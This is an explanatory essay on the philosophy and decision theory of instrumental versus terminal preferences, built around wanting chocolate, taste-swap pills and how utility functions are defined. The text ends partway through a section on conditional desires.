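# Instrumental and terminal preferences: what wanting chocolate shows about utility functions

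## Means, ends and utility functions

An instrumental preference is a preference for something because one expects it to lead to something else one wants. A terminal preference, which philosophers also call intrinsic or final, is a preference for something for its own sake. Someone who books a dentist's appointment normally prefers it instrumentally, because she wants healthy teeth and would gladly have them without the treatment. The distinction goes back to Greek ethics and also appears throughout decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes, and then use probabilities to work out which actions are good means to those outcomes.

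Instrumental and terminal preferences are easier to define than to tell apart in practice. A liking for chocolate, for example, looks terminal because few people can say what they like it for, but many would not mind a harmless change that made them enjoy another food just as much, which suggests that they want the enjoyment rather than the chocolate. How far this conclusion holds depends on whether a utility function assigns numbers to foods, experiences or whole states of the world.

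### From chocolate to the car keys

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), the American rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky starts with a person who wants chocolate and works back through the steps needed to get it. The supermarket has chocolate, but getting there means driving a mile south. To drive, the person has to get into the car, which means opening the door, which takes a key. So the person puts the keys in a pocket. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. Driving there no longer serves a purpose, so neither does getting into the car or carrying the keys. The person takes the keys back out and phones for a chocolate pizza.

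The news about the shop removed every want from the keys to the supermarket, although nothing about the keys or the car had changed. The want for chocolate remained, which is why the story ends with a telephone call. Instrumental preferences generally depend on beliefs in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who believes that fluoride prevents cavities. She may prefer fluoride toothpaste for that reason, and may well abandon the preference if she stops believing it.

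Yudkowsky first tries defining instrumental values as those that are desirable strictly on condition of their anticipated consequences. A man wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia, and if he expected it to kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. The definition seems right for penicillin, but Yudkowsky points out that it also seems to cover terminal values. If saving the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, her brother would not save her, so his wish that she live also seems to depend on consequences. Nobody would infer that he had wanted her alive only as a means to something else. A stronger preference can outweigh a terminal one without making it instrumental, but stating this precisely requires more formal tools.

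### Why the chain has to end

David Hume traced the same sort of chain in the other direction, by asking for reasons. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his 1751 book on the principles of morals, he imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason. He might instead reply that he needs health for his work, that he works for money, and that money is an instrument of pleasure, but there too he can give no further reason. Hume concludes that one thing cannot always be the reason for wanting another, without end, and that "something must be desirable on its own account".

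This is an argument that there is a last link. It does not establish what that link is or that everyone has the same one, and Hume's stopping places (pain and pleasure) come from his examples, not from the regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives a similar series of questions about why it is good to help people in need. One respondent might stop at the claim that satisfying people's needs is just good, while another might go one step further, to the pleasure this brings those people.

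Some philosophers reject the conclusion. John Dewey held that an end in one context is a means in another, so there is no timeless list of ends. Monroe Beardsley went further and argued that all value is extrinsic, partly on the ground that nobody could know that a thing had intrinsic value. According to the same encyclopedia entry, however, something might have intrinsic value even if nobody could know that it did.

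Dewey and Beardsley were writing about value. A version of Hume's conclusion that concerns preferences is harder to avoid. If someone prefers one complete course of events to another, with every consequence included, she cannot prefer it as a means, because nothing is left for it to bring about. If she is indifferent between all such pairs, she has no reason to pick up the car keys. This argument also covers wants that run in a circle (exercise for the sake of health, health for the sake of exercise), which Hume does not discuss. It does not settle which feature of the preferred course of events she likes.

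### Orderings, lotteries and expected utility

Preferences are comparisons, and decision theorists usually define them using one relation, "at least as good as". An agent strictly prefers A to B if A is at least as good for her as B and B is not at least as good as A. She is indifferent between them if each is at least as good as the other. The relation is a preference ordering if it is complete, meaning it compares any two options, and transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

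Real people sometimes violate both conditions. The best-known argument that a rational agent would not violate transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A, swaps it for C, swaps C for B, and then swaps B for A. She now has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less.

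An ordinal utility function assigns numbers to options so that u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when the agent prefers A to B. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla and vanilla to liquorice, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent those preferences, and so do 100, 7 and −4, because only their order matters. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used "utility" for pleasure or happiness, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, contemporary decision theorists typically mean only a measure of preference. In that sense, a higher utility for chocolate means that a person prefers chocolate, whether or not pleasure is the reason. The preferences need not be selfish, since a father can prefer his own death to his child's.

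Order stops being enough once results are uncertain. A lottery, in the technical sense, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and most actions amount to lotteries. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each one is given the action:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

The encyclopedia's worked example is a walker who has to decide whether to carry an umbrella, with a 0.6 probability of rain.

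| Action | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

She should take the umbrella. If the utilities 0, 5 and 10 are replaced with 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order.

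The gaps between utilities get their meaning from the agent's preferences among lotteries, an approach that Frank Ramsey pioneered and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined. With utilities of 0, 5 and 10, the walker is indifferent between carrying the umbrella for certain and a gamble with an even chance of "dry, free" or "wet". With 2, 4 and 8, she is indifferent when the chance of "dry, free" is only one in three (1/3 × 8 + 2/3 × 2 = 4), so she minds carrying the umbrella more, relative to getting wet. Her choices among lotteries fix her utilities, except that one can still multiply them all by the same positive number and add a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

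### Two types of number

Yudkowsky's formal system separates ends from means by giving them different types, like whole numbers and text in a programming language that doesn't allow the two to be mixed. The system has a list of outcomes (the sister lives, the sister dies), a list of actions (give penicillin, don't), and two functions. The utility function takes an outcome and returns a number, here 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. The conditional probability function takes an action and returns a probability for each outcome. Her probability of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. These are also the expected utilities of the two actions, so the brother gives the penicillin.

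Outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility. Both are real numbers, but they are different kinds of quantity, as Yudkowsky shows by comparing them to wind speed and temperature. Terminal preferences go into the utility function. The simple system has no entry for instrumental preferences, and what corresponds to them comes from the probabilities. Suppose the brother comes to believe that penicillin would cut his sister's chance of recovery to 0.1. The expected utility of giving it drops below the 0.3 of doing nothing, so he no longer wants to give it, although his utility function hasn't changed. The black hole is no longer a puzzle either, because "She recovers and then the Earth is gone" is a separate outcome with a very low utility.

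Yudkowsky uses the types to explain what is wrong with a common argument about selfishness. A philosopher claims that a mother who helps her son really wants only her own happiness. His opponent mentions a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck. The philosopher answers that she must have attached great importance to that decision. This answer makes a type error, which would stop a program in a typed language from compiling. His original claim was about which outcomes have utility for her, but his answer is about how highly she rated an action, and anyone could say that of any deliberate choice, whatever its aim.

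Real planners need intermediate goals because nobody can evaluate every complete sequence of actions. If a state B reliably leads to C, aiming at B saves effort. On this account, B's instrumental value is a stored shortcut, and B loses that value wherever it stops leading to C. For example, someone who wants to get into her car to buy chocolate will not tear the door off with a steam shovel, even though that would get her in.

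### Counting the same good twice

If a means gets its value from the end, then adding the two together counts one good twice. Suppose that eating chocolate is worth 10 to someone, eating the pear in her kitchen is worth 12, and the drive to the shop for chocolate is free and certain to succeed. She should eat the pear. But if she also credits each step towards the chocolate with the value of what it leads to, she adds 10 for having the keys, 10 for sitting in the car and 10 for standing in the shop. The chocolate plan then totals 40 and beats the pear, although it still gets her only one bar of chocolate. Changing cars on the way would raise the total to 50. On a day when chocolate is the only food available, she can correctly value the keys at 10, but that is the value of the chocolate they help her get and should not be added to it.

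When something is both a means and an end, its value must be summed without counting anything twice. A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's post imagines an agent that wants only to eat. Each meal is worth T, the present meal is certain, and each later meal is half as likely as the one before it. Eating now is worth T as an end, and another T/2 + T/4 + … = T as a means, because it makes the later meals possible. The total is 2T, which counts each meal once. The commenter's formula, taken literally, gives 3T because it adds T to a series that already includes the present meal.

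Christine Korsgaard's example of a gorgeously enamelled frying pan is trickier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she suggests that people value such luxurious instruments for their own sakes, but on condition that they are useful. If a cook assigns a utility of 10 to the meal and a further 1 to cooking it in that pan, the correct total is 11, because the pan's 1 is not part of the meal's 10, even though it would disappear if the pan were no longer any good for cooking.

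### What the function takes as inputs

None of these formulas specifies what counts as an outcome. A utility function's domain is the set of things it assigns numbers to, and there is more than one candidate. Economists commonly use bundles of goods, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences observes that whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Most philosophers take the objects of preference (the things an agent ranks) to be propositions. In Richard Jeffrey's version, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, and its utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the worlds in which it is true. Choosing between two pieces of candy then means preferring a world in which one eats the first to a world in which one eats the second.

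Ana enjoys chocolate a great deal and vanilla only mildly, and she picks chocolate whenever she can have either. Her utility function over foods might be u(chocolate) = 1 and u(vanilla) = 0. Her utility function over experiences might be u(strong enjoyment) = 1 and u(mild enjoyment) = 0. A utility function over whole states of the world takes full descriptions of how things go as inputs, including both the food and the enjoyment. It could assign different utilities to two evenings that are identical for Ana and differ only in whether the cocoa farmer got paid, which she will never find out. Philosophers dispute whether such facts belong in a person's utility at all.

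The three can be compared by writing each of them over the same four states:

| State | Only the food counts | Only the experience counts | Both count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chocolate, strong enjoyment | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Vanilla, strong enjoyment | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Chocolate, mild enjoyment | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vanilla, mild enjoyment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With her current tastes, Ana can bring about only two of these states, chocolate with strong enjoyment and vanilla with mild enjoyment. Every column ranks the chocolate state higher, so all of them are consistent with her choosing chocolate. The columns differ on strongly enjoyed vanilla and mildly enjoyed chocolate, which she will experience only if her tastes change.

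## The argument that preferring chocolate is instrumental

Ana cannot change her tastes at will, but she can say what she would think of a change. Suppose someone offers her a taste pill, an imaginary drug that alters which foods a person enjoys and does nothing else. This one would swap her two flavours, so that she enjoyed vanilla as much as she enjoys chocolate now, and chocolate as mildly as she now enjoys vanilla. If Ana sees no loss in the swap, her answer supplies the main premise of an argument that her preference for chocolate is instrumental:

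1. Ana prefers chocolate to vanilla.
2. If a pill made vanilla give her the enjoyment that chocolate gives her now, she would be content, judging today, to have vanilla.
3. If someone is content with a substitute that keeps G and lacks X, she wants X only for the sake of G.

Therefore, Ana wants chocolate only for the enjoyment.

If G in premise 3 is enjoyment and X is chocolate, the conclusion follows. Premise 3 is a general principle about means that works well in ordinary cases. For example, the person in Yudkowsky's story wanted car keys only to get chocolate, since they were content when a pizza delivery brought chocolate and made the keys unnecessary. Chocolate may be a harder case, because enjoying it could be part of eating it, and because people stop wanting some things when they lose the taste for them. The argument also depends on premise 2, which is a stronger claim than it looks.

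### What Ana has to be content with

Premise 2 includes the words "judging today" because Ana's choices after taking the pill would not show what she wants now. She would pick vanilla then because she would enjoy it more, just as she would pick soap if the pill had made soap delicious. The premise is true only if Ana, while she still loves chocolate, does not mind the prospect of an evening eating vanilla that she will strongly enjoy.

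"Content" also has to mean more than "willing". Suppose someone values both the food and the experience, with a utility of 3 for strongly enjoyed chocolate, 2 for strongly enjoyed vanilla and 0 for mildly enjoyed vanilla. If the shop has run out of chocolate, she will take the pill, since it raises her utility from 0 to 2. But she still cares about chocolate itself, and would pay something to have it instead of equally enjoyed vanilla. If Ana wants chocolate *only* for the enjoyment, she must be indifferent between the two desserts when she would enjoy them equally, and so unwilling to pay even a cent extra for the chocolate.

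The flavour also comes between the food and the enjoyment. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in a passage quoted in Mulligan's *Is preference primitive?*, asks what a person is doing when he prefers apples to pears. One possible answer is that he likes the taste of apples better, so he really prefers one taste to another. But preferring a taste is different from preferring enjoyment. After the pill, vanilla would still taste of vanilla, but Ana would enjoy that taste more.

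Two substitutes distinguish these possibilities. The first is an imitation bar that contains no cocoa but tastes exactly like chocolate and gives Ana the same enjoyment. If she is content with it, she doesn't want the cocoa for its own sake. The second is vanilla after the pill, which gives her the same enjoyment without the cocoa or the flavour. A chocolatier who has spent years learning to tell beans apart might accept the imitation but refuse the pill, because she would hate to lose her pleasure in that particular flavour. For her, premise 2 is false, and premise 3 shows at most that she doesn't want the cocoa for its own sake.

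Taste pills don't exist, so this argument depends on people's predictions about their own reactions. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky recommends asking questions of the form "Would you do X if Y" to find out where a value comes from, though he warns of pitfalls such as misleading dilemmas. He thinks people need these questions because means and ends feel much alike. "We should ban guns" and "We should save lives" both feel like moral beliefs, and a person who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may take a moment to notice that she wants less crime because she values people's lives and happiness.

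### Why the swap seems harmless

A joke about spinach gives some reason to trust people's answers when the subject is food. David Enoch's *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)* borrows it from Korsgaard. A child who hates spinach says he is glad he hates it, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. According to Enoch, the child holds his dislike fixed while imagining himself without it. If he liked spinach, he would no longer have that reason not to eat it. Ana would make the same mistake if she refused the pill because she would end up eating vanilla, which she now finds dull.

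Enoch tries the joke on other subjects, where it stops being funny. A woman is glad she wasn't born in the Middle Ages, because she would have believed that the Earth is at the centre of the universe, and that is false. A man is glad he didn't grow up in the eighteenth century, because he would have accepted slavery, and slavery is wrong. Both remarks make sense. Enoch concludes that people treat astronomy and morality as independent of their own responses, but treat likes and dislikes in food as being about themselves.

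He leaves music as an exercise for the reader. Someone who would happily swap chocolate for vanilla might hesitate to take a pill that made her love advertising jingles as much as she now loves Bach. If so, premise 2 is true of her taste in desserts but not of her taste in music. The joke is weaker evidence for the conclusion about enjoyment. It suggests that the fact that Ana doesn't much like vanilla now gives her no reason to avoid vanilla that she would like, but liking a food could mean enjoying it or simply wanting it.

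In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky recalls the futurist Greg Stock telling him that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and would be so much more fun that the real thing couldn't compete. Yudkowsky replied that he would make sure never to take them. The pills would give him the joy without the discovery. He isn't content with that, so premise 3 gives no reason to say that he wants discoveries only for the joy. The chocolate argument therefore applies only where a person would accept the substitute, and doesn't show that every want is a want for pleasure.

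### An apple, a chocolate and a banana

The same question arises in a slightly more complicated choice. Ben prefers apples to chocolate and chocolate to bananas. He can have a chocolate now, or he can take a pill that reverses his tastes and then choose between an apple and a banana. He would now get 10 points of enjoyment from the apple, 6 from the chocolate and 2 from the banana. After the pill, he would get 2 from the apple, 6 from the chocolate and 10 from the banana. He knows he would then pick the banana, the snack he now likes least.

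Suppose Ben's utility function assigns numbers to foods, and the numbers happen to match his present enjoyment: 10 for an apple, 6 for a chocolate and 2 for a banana. He has to judge both options by the function he has now. The chocolate is worth 6, and the pill leads to a banana, which is worth 2, so he should refuse the pill. If his utility function assigns numbers to enjoyment instead, with each point worth one unit, the chocolate is still worth 6, but the banana he eats after the pill is worth 10, so he should take the pill.

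| Plan | Enjoyment | Utility if foods count | Utility if enjoyment counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse the pill, eat the chocolate | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Take the pill, eat the banana | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Take the pill, eat the apple | 2 | 10 | 2 |

Ben doesn't expect to follow the plan in the bottom row, because after the pill he will prefer the banana. But if only foods count, that plan is the best of the three, so he should take the pill and, if he can, arrange for a friend to make him eat the apple, although he will barely enjoy it. Hardly anyone wants that from a snack, which is a reason to doubt that people's utility functions for snacks depend on the food alone.

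It would be too quick to infer that Ben cares only about enjoyment. He might care about both, with a weight w on the food and 1 − w on the enjoyment:

U = w × (food score) + (1 − w) × (enjoyment)

The chocolate is worth 6 whatever w is, because both of its scores are 6. The banana after the pill is worth 2w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 8w, which is more than 6 when w is less than one half. With w = 0.4, for example, it is worth 6.8. Ben would then take the pill even though he cares quite a lot about which food he eats, because the four extra points of enjoyment would make up for eating a banana.

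A weaker pill gives clearer evidence. Suppose it makes a banana exactly as enjoyable as a chocolate is now, at 6 points. The banana is then worth 2w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 4w, and Ben is indifferent between it and the chocolate only if w is zero. Premise 2 compares chocolate with an equally enjoyable substitute because a person could accept a more enjoyable one and still want chocolate partly for itself.

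### The taste function

If enjoyment is what counts, the numbers in Ben's case come from two functions. A taste function takes a food and returns the enjoyment it gives a particular person, so for Ben, before the pill, Taste(apple) = 10, Taste(chocolate) = 6 and Taste(banana) = 2. His utility function takes the enjoyment as its input. Imagine that he cares equally about two things, how good his food tastes and how good his book is. A second function, Book, gives a score to whatever he is reading, and his utility is the sum:

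U(Taste(x), Book(x)) = Taste(x) + Book(x)

Here x stands for the food in the first function and the book in the second. If Ben's novel scores 5, an evening with the novel and a chocolate is worth 6 + 5 = 11. After the pill, an evening with the same novel and a banana is worth 10 + 5 = 15. The pill has changed the scores that Taste returns for an apple and a banana, but U still adds the food and book scores. On this description, the pill changes Ben's taste function but not his utility function.

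The description explains why Ben might take the pill without feeling that he was giving anything up. Similarly, a shopper who wants to spend as little as possible buys different groceries when prices change, but her aim stays the same.

Economists have a related idea, that a person's preferences over consumer goods depend on the goods' characteristics. According to the decision theorists Dietrich and List, Kelvin Lancaster proposed this in 1966. Enjoyment differs from a characteristic such as sugar content because it depends on the eater as well as the food, so a pill can change how much Ben enjoys a banana without changing the banana.

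One could also combine Taste and U into a single function from foods to utilities. It would give the apple the highest utility before the pill and the lowest afterwards, so anyone who called it Ben's utility function would say that the pill had changed it. The two descriptions predict the same choices. The notation can't show which is right, because one can write almost any function as one function inside another. One could describe even a pill that made Ben not mind murder as a change to an inner function.

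The reason for treating Taste as separate is that Ben now judges that a banana he enjoys would be better than a chocolate he enjoys less. If the thought of becoming a banana eater horrified him, it would make more sense to say that the pill changed what he wanted. The formula therefore expresses the assumption in premise 2 and adds no evidence for it.

### Why chocolate can count as terminal

Other writers use food as a standard example of something people want for its own sake. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page about the goals of artificial superintelligence on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives "fun, or delicious food" as examples of terminal goals. The word "delicious" leaves it somewhat unclear whether the goal is the food or the pleasure. *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, on the online reference site Arbital, uses chocolate as its main example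 of a terminal preference.

Arbital defines a terminal preference as one "derived locally rather than by looking at further or distant consequences". It explains "locally" by describing reality as a web of events linked by cause and effect. An event's instrumental value depends on what comes later in the web, but one can usually work out its terminal value by looking at the event alone.

Suppose the world ended just after Ana swallowed her last bite of chocolate. Eating it would still have been worthwhile to her, whereas a drive to the shop would have been wasted if the world had ended on the way. Some terminal goods take longer. A friendship might be good because of how it develops over many years. Arbital allows for this by evaluating the whole history up to some point, since that history has a definite amount of goodness whatever happens next.

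Arbital adds the condition that a person who enjoys eating chocolate should "otherwise approve of this enjoyment". Someone who regards her sweet tooth as an affliction might not endorse the preference. A more ordinary dieter approves of the enjoyment but knows that chocolate contains too much sugar for her. She has a terminal preference for eating it and an instrumental reason not to. Even if she decides not to eat it, her preference is still terminal, like the brother's wish to save his sister.

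Arbital's view is closer to the taste-pill argument than the opposite labels suggest, because the event it treats as valuable, *enjoying* a piece of chocolate, already includes the enjoyment. If we divide that event into the chocolate melting on Ana's tongue and the pleasure that follows a moment later, the melting gets its value from the pleasure it leads to, so it is instrumental by Arbital's own definition. The definition gives no rule for how finely to divide events, so it can't settle whether chocolate or enjoyment is the terminal good.

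*Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* does separate the food from the pleasure. It classifies a cake's goodness as instrumental because the cake helps to produce a positive taste experience. But hedonism holds that only experiences are good or bad in themselves, so anyone who accepts it has to classify cake this way. The example illustrates the theory but gives little independent support to the conclusion about Ana.

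Mulligan gives a reason not to explain preferences for things by preferences for something else. Von Wright suspected that preferring one country to another amounts to preferring some state of affairs, such as living there or visiting, although he did not claim this is always so. Mulligan replies that if someone asks why you prefer living in Sweden to living in France, a good answer is that you prefer Sweden to France. In that case your preference for the country explains your preference for living there, so the two can't be the same preference.

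Ana could similarly say that she ordered the chocolate dessert because she prefers chocolate. That would be sensible, but the waiter could ask why she prefers chocolate, and she could sensibly reply that she enjoys it more. Mulligan's example shows that a preference for a thing can explain a preference for doing something with it, but it doesn't show whether enjoyment explains the preference for the thing.

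### Changing beliefs and changing tastes

People who regard chocolate as a terminal preference also argue from another test, which is whether a want depends on a belief. A woman who eats spinach because she believes it is healthy might well stop wanting it if she lost that belief, like the buyer of fluoride toothpaste. Her want can also be mistaken, in that it can rest on a false or badly supported belief. Ana's want for chocolate doesn't depend on such a belief. She would go on liking chocolate even if she learned that it does nothing for her heart and is bad for her teeth. By this test, wanting spinach for health is instrumental and wanting chocolate is terminal.

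A set of terminal preferences can still be faulty, for example if it is circular like the stamp collector's. But the fault is then in the combination, and new information would not necessarily correct any one preference.

The taste pill gives the opposite result for chocolate. Ana is content with vanilla that she enjoys equally, so by premise 3 she wants chocolate only for the enjoyment. If a pill made the woman who eats spinach enjoy crisps exactly as much as she enjoys spinach now, she would still want the spinach, because the crisps wouldn't make her healthy. She would lose that preference if her beliefs about health changed, whereas Ana would lose hers if what she enjoys changed.

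The two tests give different results because they measure different things. The test by beliefs keeps a person's tastes fixed and changes her beliefs about what the food leads to. Yudkowsky's formal system puts those beliefs in the conditional probability function, so this test shows whether a want depends on that function. The test by changed tastes keeps her beliefs accurate and changes the food's effect on her. It shows which features of an outcome matter to her, and therefore what her utility function should take as input.

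A preference can pass one test and fail the other. Someone might have a favourite pen that she doesn't consciously value for any purpose. If she loses it and a friend gives her another that is just as pleasant to use, she may not miss the old one. She never derived her preference from a forecast, in Arbital's sense, but she accepts a replacement. Ana can likewise want chocolate without first predicting how much she will enjoy it.

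Ana's want does depend on the belief that she will enjoy the chocolate. If she learnt that the bar in her hand was brown soap, or that a heavy cold would stop her tasting anything, she would lose interest in it. Hume makes the same point about fruit in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He "may desire any fruit as of an excellent relish", but his longing stops when someone convinces him of his mistake. Chocolate therefore counts as terminal under the test by beliefs only if the test leaves out beliefs about enjoyment; otherwise the result is the same as with the taste pill.

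Leaving them out is partly justified, because people can stop wanting something when they learn a fact, even if they never wanted it as a means to anything. An art collector who wants a Vermeer for its own sake will stop wanting a particular canvas when she discovers that it is a forgery. She was mistaken about what the canvas was, not about what it would lead to. Hume makes a similar distinction. Immediately after his fruit example, he discusses actions that he wills only as a means to something he desires. He calls this willing "only secondary" because it depends on his supposing that the actions will cause the desired result.

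Ana's mistake about the soap is harder to classify, because she was wrong both about what the bar was and about how much pleasure it would give her. Hume thinks that the prospect of pleasure first attracts people to an object, and that the attraction then spreads to the object's causes and effects. He attributes the desire for fruit to expected pleasure, as the taste-pill argument does, but he also distinguishes the fruit from the steps someone takes to get it, as Arbital does. The two sides differ mainly on whether Ana's belief that she will enjoy the chocolate is about the eating itself or about a consequence of eating.

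According to Dietrich and List, von Wright drew a different distinction in 1963, between extrinsic preferences, which a person has for certain reasons, and intrinsic preferences, which she has without such reasons. If Ana says that she prefers chocolate because she enjoys it more, she seems to have given a reason, which would make her preference extrinsic. But if "I enjoy it more" just means that she likes chocolate better, she has given no reason and her preference is intrinsic.

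### Whether the distinction misleads

Some critics respond to disagreements like this by rejecting the distinction between instrumental and terminal wants. One of their arguments compares wants with genes. The genes for chlorophyll are so important to plants that they hardly ever change. They came early, and so many later genes depend on them that replacing them would be very difficult. Many other genes help plants to survive and pass on the chlorophyll genes. An observer could therefore make good predictions by pretending that evolution wanted to preserve the chlorophyll genes and used the others as means, even though evolution has no such aim.

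The critics suggest that human wants develop in a similar way. A child starts with a few wants and finds strategies for satisfying them. Some of these strategies become settled wants, and the child then develops strategies for satisfying those too. One can describe the resulting wants by how much each influences the others and how easily the person could replace it, without sorting them into means and ends. On this view, Ana's willingness to switch to vanilla shows that her want for chocolate is easy to replace. Ease of replacement is a matter of degree, as was the weight Ben put on the food, which could be anything from zero to one.

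The developmental story doesn't fit every want. Many people work for money for years without growing to love their jobs. People also love some things the first time they try them, with no purpose in mind, and a child's first piece of chocolate may well be one of them. Even where the story is correct, it is useful to know which wants depend on beliefs. The woman who eats spinach for her health should care whether spinach is actually good for her, however long she has been eating it.

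A different objection is that wants may not form a hierarchy with terminal ones at the top. A woman might want to marry her boyfriend and also want to make him happy. If marrying him would make him happy, one want supports the other. If it turned out that marriage would not affect his happiness, she would still have both wants, and if it would make him miserable, they would conflict. By contrast, the wish to drive to a shop for chocolate disappears if the shop turns out to have none.

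The natural reply is that she has two terminal preferences, and that marrying him may be a means to his happiness as well as an end. A utility function can represent both preferences by assigning numbers to outcomes that specify whether they marry and whether he is happy. But the example gives us good reason not to assume that a person can't want something as both a means and an end. Ana might want chocolate partly for itself and partly for the enjoyment. She would then accept the pill only if vanilla gave her enough extra pleasure.

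The critics also object to how examples such as the drive to the supermarket identify terminal values. They argue that chocolate is at the end of the chain because the story stops there, and that more questions might reveal something else the person wants it for. They suspect that people often call a want terminal when they haven't thought hard enough about what it is for. This is a fair warning about chocolate, since one more question is enough to bring up enjoyment. But it doesn't remove the need for terminal preferences, because a preference between complete courses of events can't be a preference for a means.

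## Means to enjoyment, instance of enjoyment, or conditional want

According to premise 3, if Ana is content with a substitute that gives her the enjoyment without the chocolate, she wants chocolate only for the sake of the enjoyment. That inference is right for the car keys, which were a means. But people also accept substitutes for things that are not means. Someone who wants some exercise may be as happy to run as to swim, although swimming is a form of exercise rather than a means to it. Someone else who plans to go out for a beer after work, but no longer feels like one by six o'clock, goes home without feeling she has missed out, even though she never wanted the beer as a means of getting home.

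Ana's answer about the taste pill could fit any of three patterns. Chocolate may be a means to a separate state of enjoyment, much as the keys were a means to the chocolate. Eating chocolate with relish may be an instance of enjoyment, as swimming is an instance of exercise. Or she may want chocolate for itself, provided she still likes it.

### Chocolate as a cause of enjoyment

On the causal explanation, the chocolate causes an enjoyment distinct from it, and Ana wants the chocolate only because she expects that enjoyment. *How Do We Differ When We Differ in Taste?*, a philosophy paper about people who disagree over food, uses cold medicine as an example of something liked only for its effects. A person with a sore throat likes that the medicine will ease the pain, but doesn't like taking it for its own sake. The paper also explains a taste for olives by what they cause. Adrie likes eating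 olives and Beiro doesn't. Eating an olive causes an experience in each of them, and Adrie likes eating olives because she likes her experience for its own sake. The account doesn't cover every taste. Some people have a taste for collecting old photographs, and their attitudes to their own experiences probably don't explain it.

If chocolate is only a cause of enjoyment, Ana should be indifferent between any two evenings that contain the same amount of enjoyment, so she should accept the swap. She should be willing to pay for the pill if it made vanilla more enjoyable than chocolate is now.

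But enjoyment may not be separate from tasting the way relief is separate from medicine. The philosopher Chris Heathwood, whose view the paper discusses, holds that a sensation is a pleasure when the person having it wants to be having it for its own sake. If he is right, Ana's enjoyment consists in her having a certain sensation and wanting it. His opponents think that pleasantness belongs to the experience itself, usually to how it feels. On either view, the chocolate causes the experience, but tasting it need not be a means to enjoying it.

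### Eating chocolate as an instance of enjoyment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes someone whose sleep is disturbed by a drunken reveller. She feels like yelling at him, but wants not to act on the urge. If she is worried that he will throw rocks at her window, keeping quiet is a means of preventing that. But she may also want to be civil and tolerant for its own sake, and keeping quiet is an instance of civility rather than a means to it. The entry calls a wish to keep quiet for this reason a realizer desire. So a realizer preference is a preference for something because it is an instance of what one wants. Arpaly and Schroeder discuss realizer desires alongside intrinsic and instrumental ones in *In Praise of Desire*.

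Suppose Ana wants enjoyment for its own sake. Eating chocolate with relish is an instance of enjoyment. The relish is essential, since chewing a piece with a blocked nose is not an instance of enjoyment. A bar in its wrapper is not one either, but it might be a means to eating with relish, so one plan can include both a means to enjoyment and an instance of it.

On this explanation, Ana should accept any other equally good instance of the same end. She accepts vanilla because she would enjoy it just as much. What else she would accept depends on how broad her end is. An equally enjoyable hour at the cinema will do if she wants to enjoy herself, but not if she wants to enjoy a dessert.

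Adrian Piper's *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* distinguishes how an end contributes to happiness from how a person wants it. Deep friendships and fulfilling work may always come with happiness and be part of it, in which case Piper calls them structurally constitutive of it. But someone might pursue a friendship only for the happiness that results. The friendship is then "intentionally instrumental", because she treats it as a means to happiness even though it is part of her happiness. Ana could want dessert in the same way, so knowing what enjoyment consists of would not be enough to tell us how she wants her chocolate.

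### Wanting chocolate on a condition

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes some desires as "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". *Desire and Satisfaction* (Shaw, 2019) reports Parfit's example of a desire to go swimming when the moon rises. If the swimmer no longer feels like swimming by then, her earlier desire gives her no reason to do it. Other desires still matter after they have gone. Shaw imagines a woman who wants David Bowie's "Heroes" played at her funeral. Her executor has some reason to play it, even though she no longer has any desires.

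Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley analyse such cases by giving each desire both an object and a condition. If the condition holds, getting the object satisfies the desire and missing it frustrates it. If the condition fails, they call the desire cancelled, and compare it to a bet that is off. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post about their work, gives the example of wanting an ice cream later "if I still feel like it". The post checks that this desire is conditional by asking the writer's earlier self whether he wants the ice cream even if he won't feel like it when the time comes. He answers, "of course not!"

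A cancelled desire differs from an outweighed one. A dieter who turns down chocolate for her health may be sorry to miss it, but someone who has stopped wanting chocolate has no reason to be. A conditional desire also differs from a desire for two things together. The post discusses a person who wants tea on condition that there is sugar, and concludes that she probably just wants tea with sugar, because she is disappointed when the sugar runs out.

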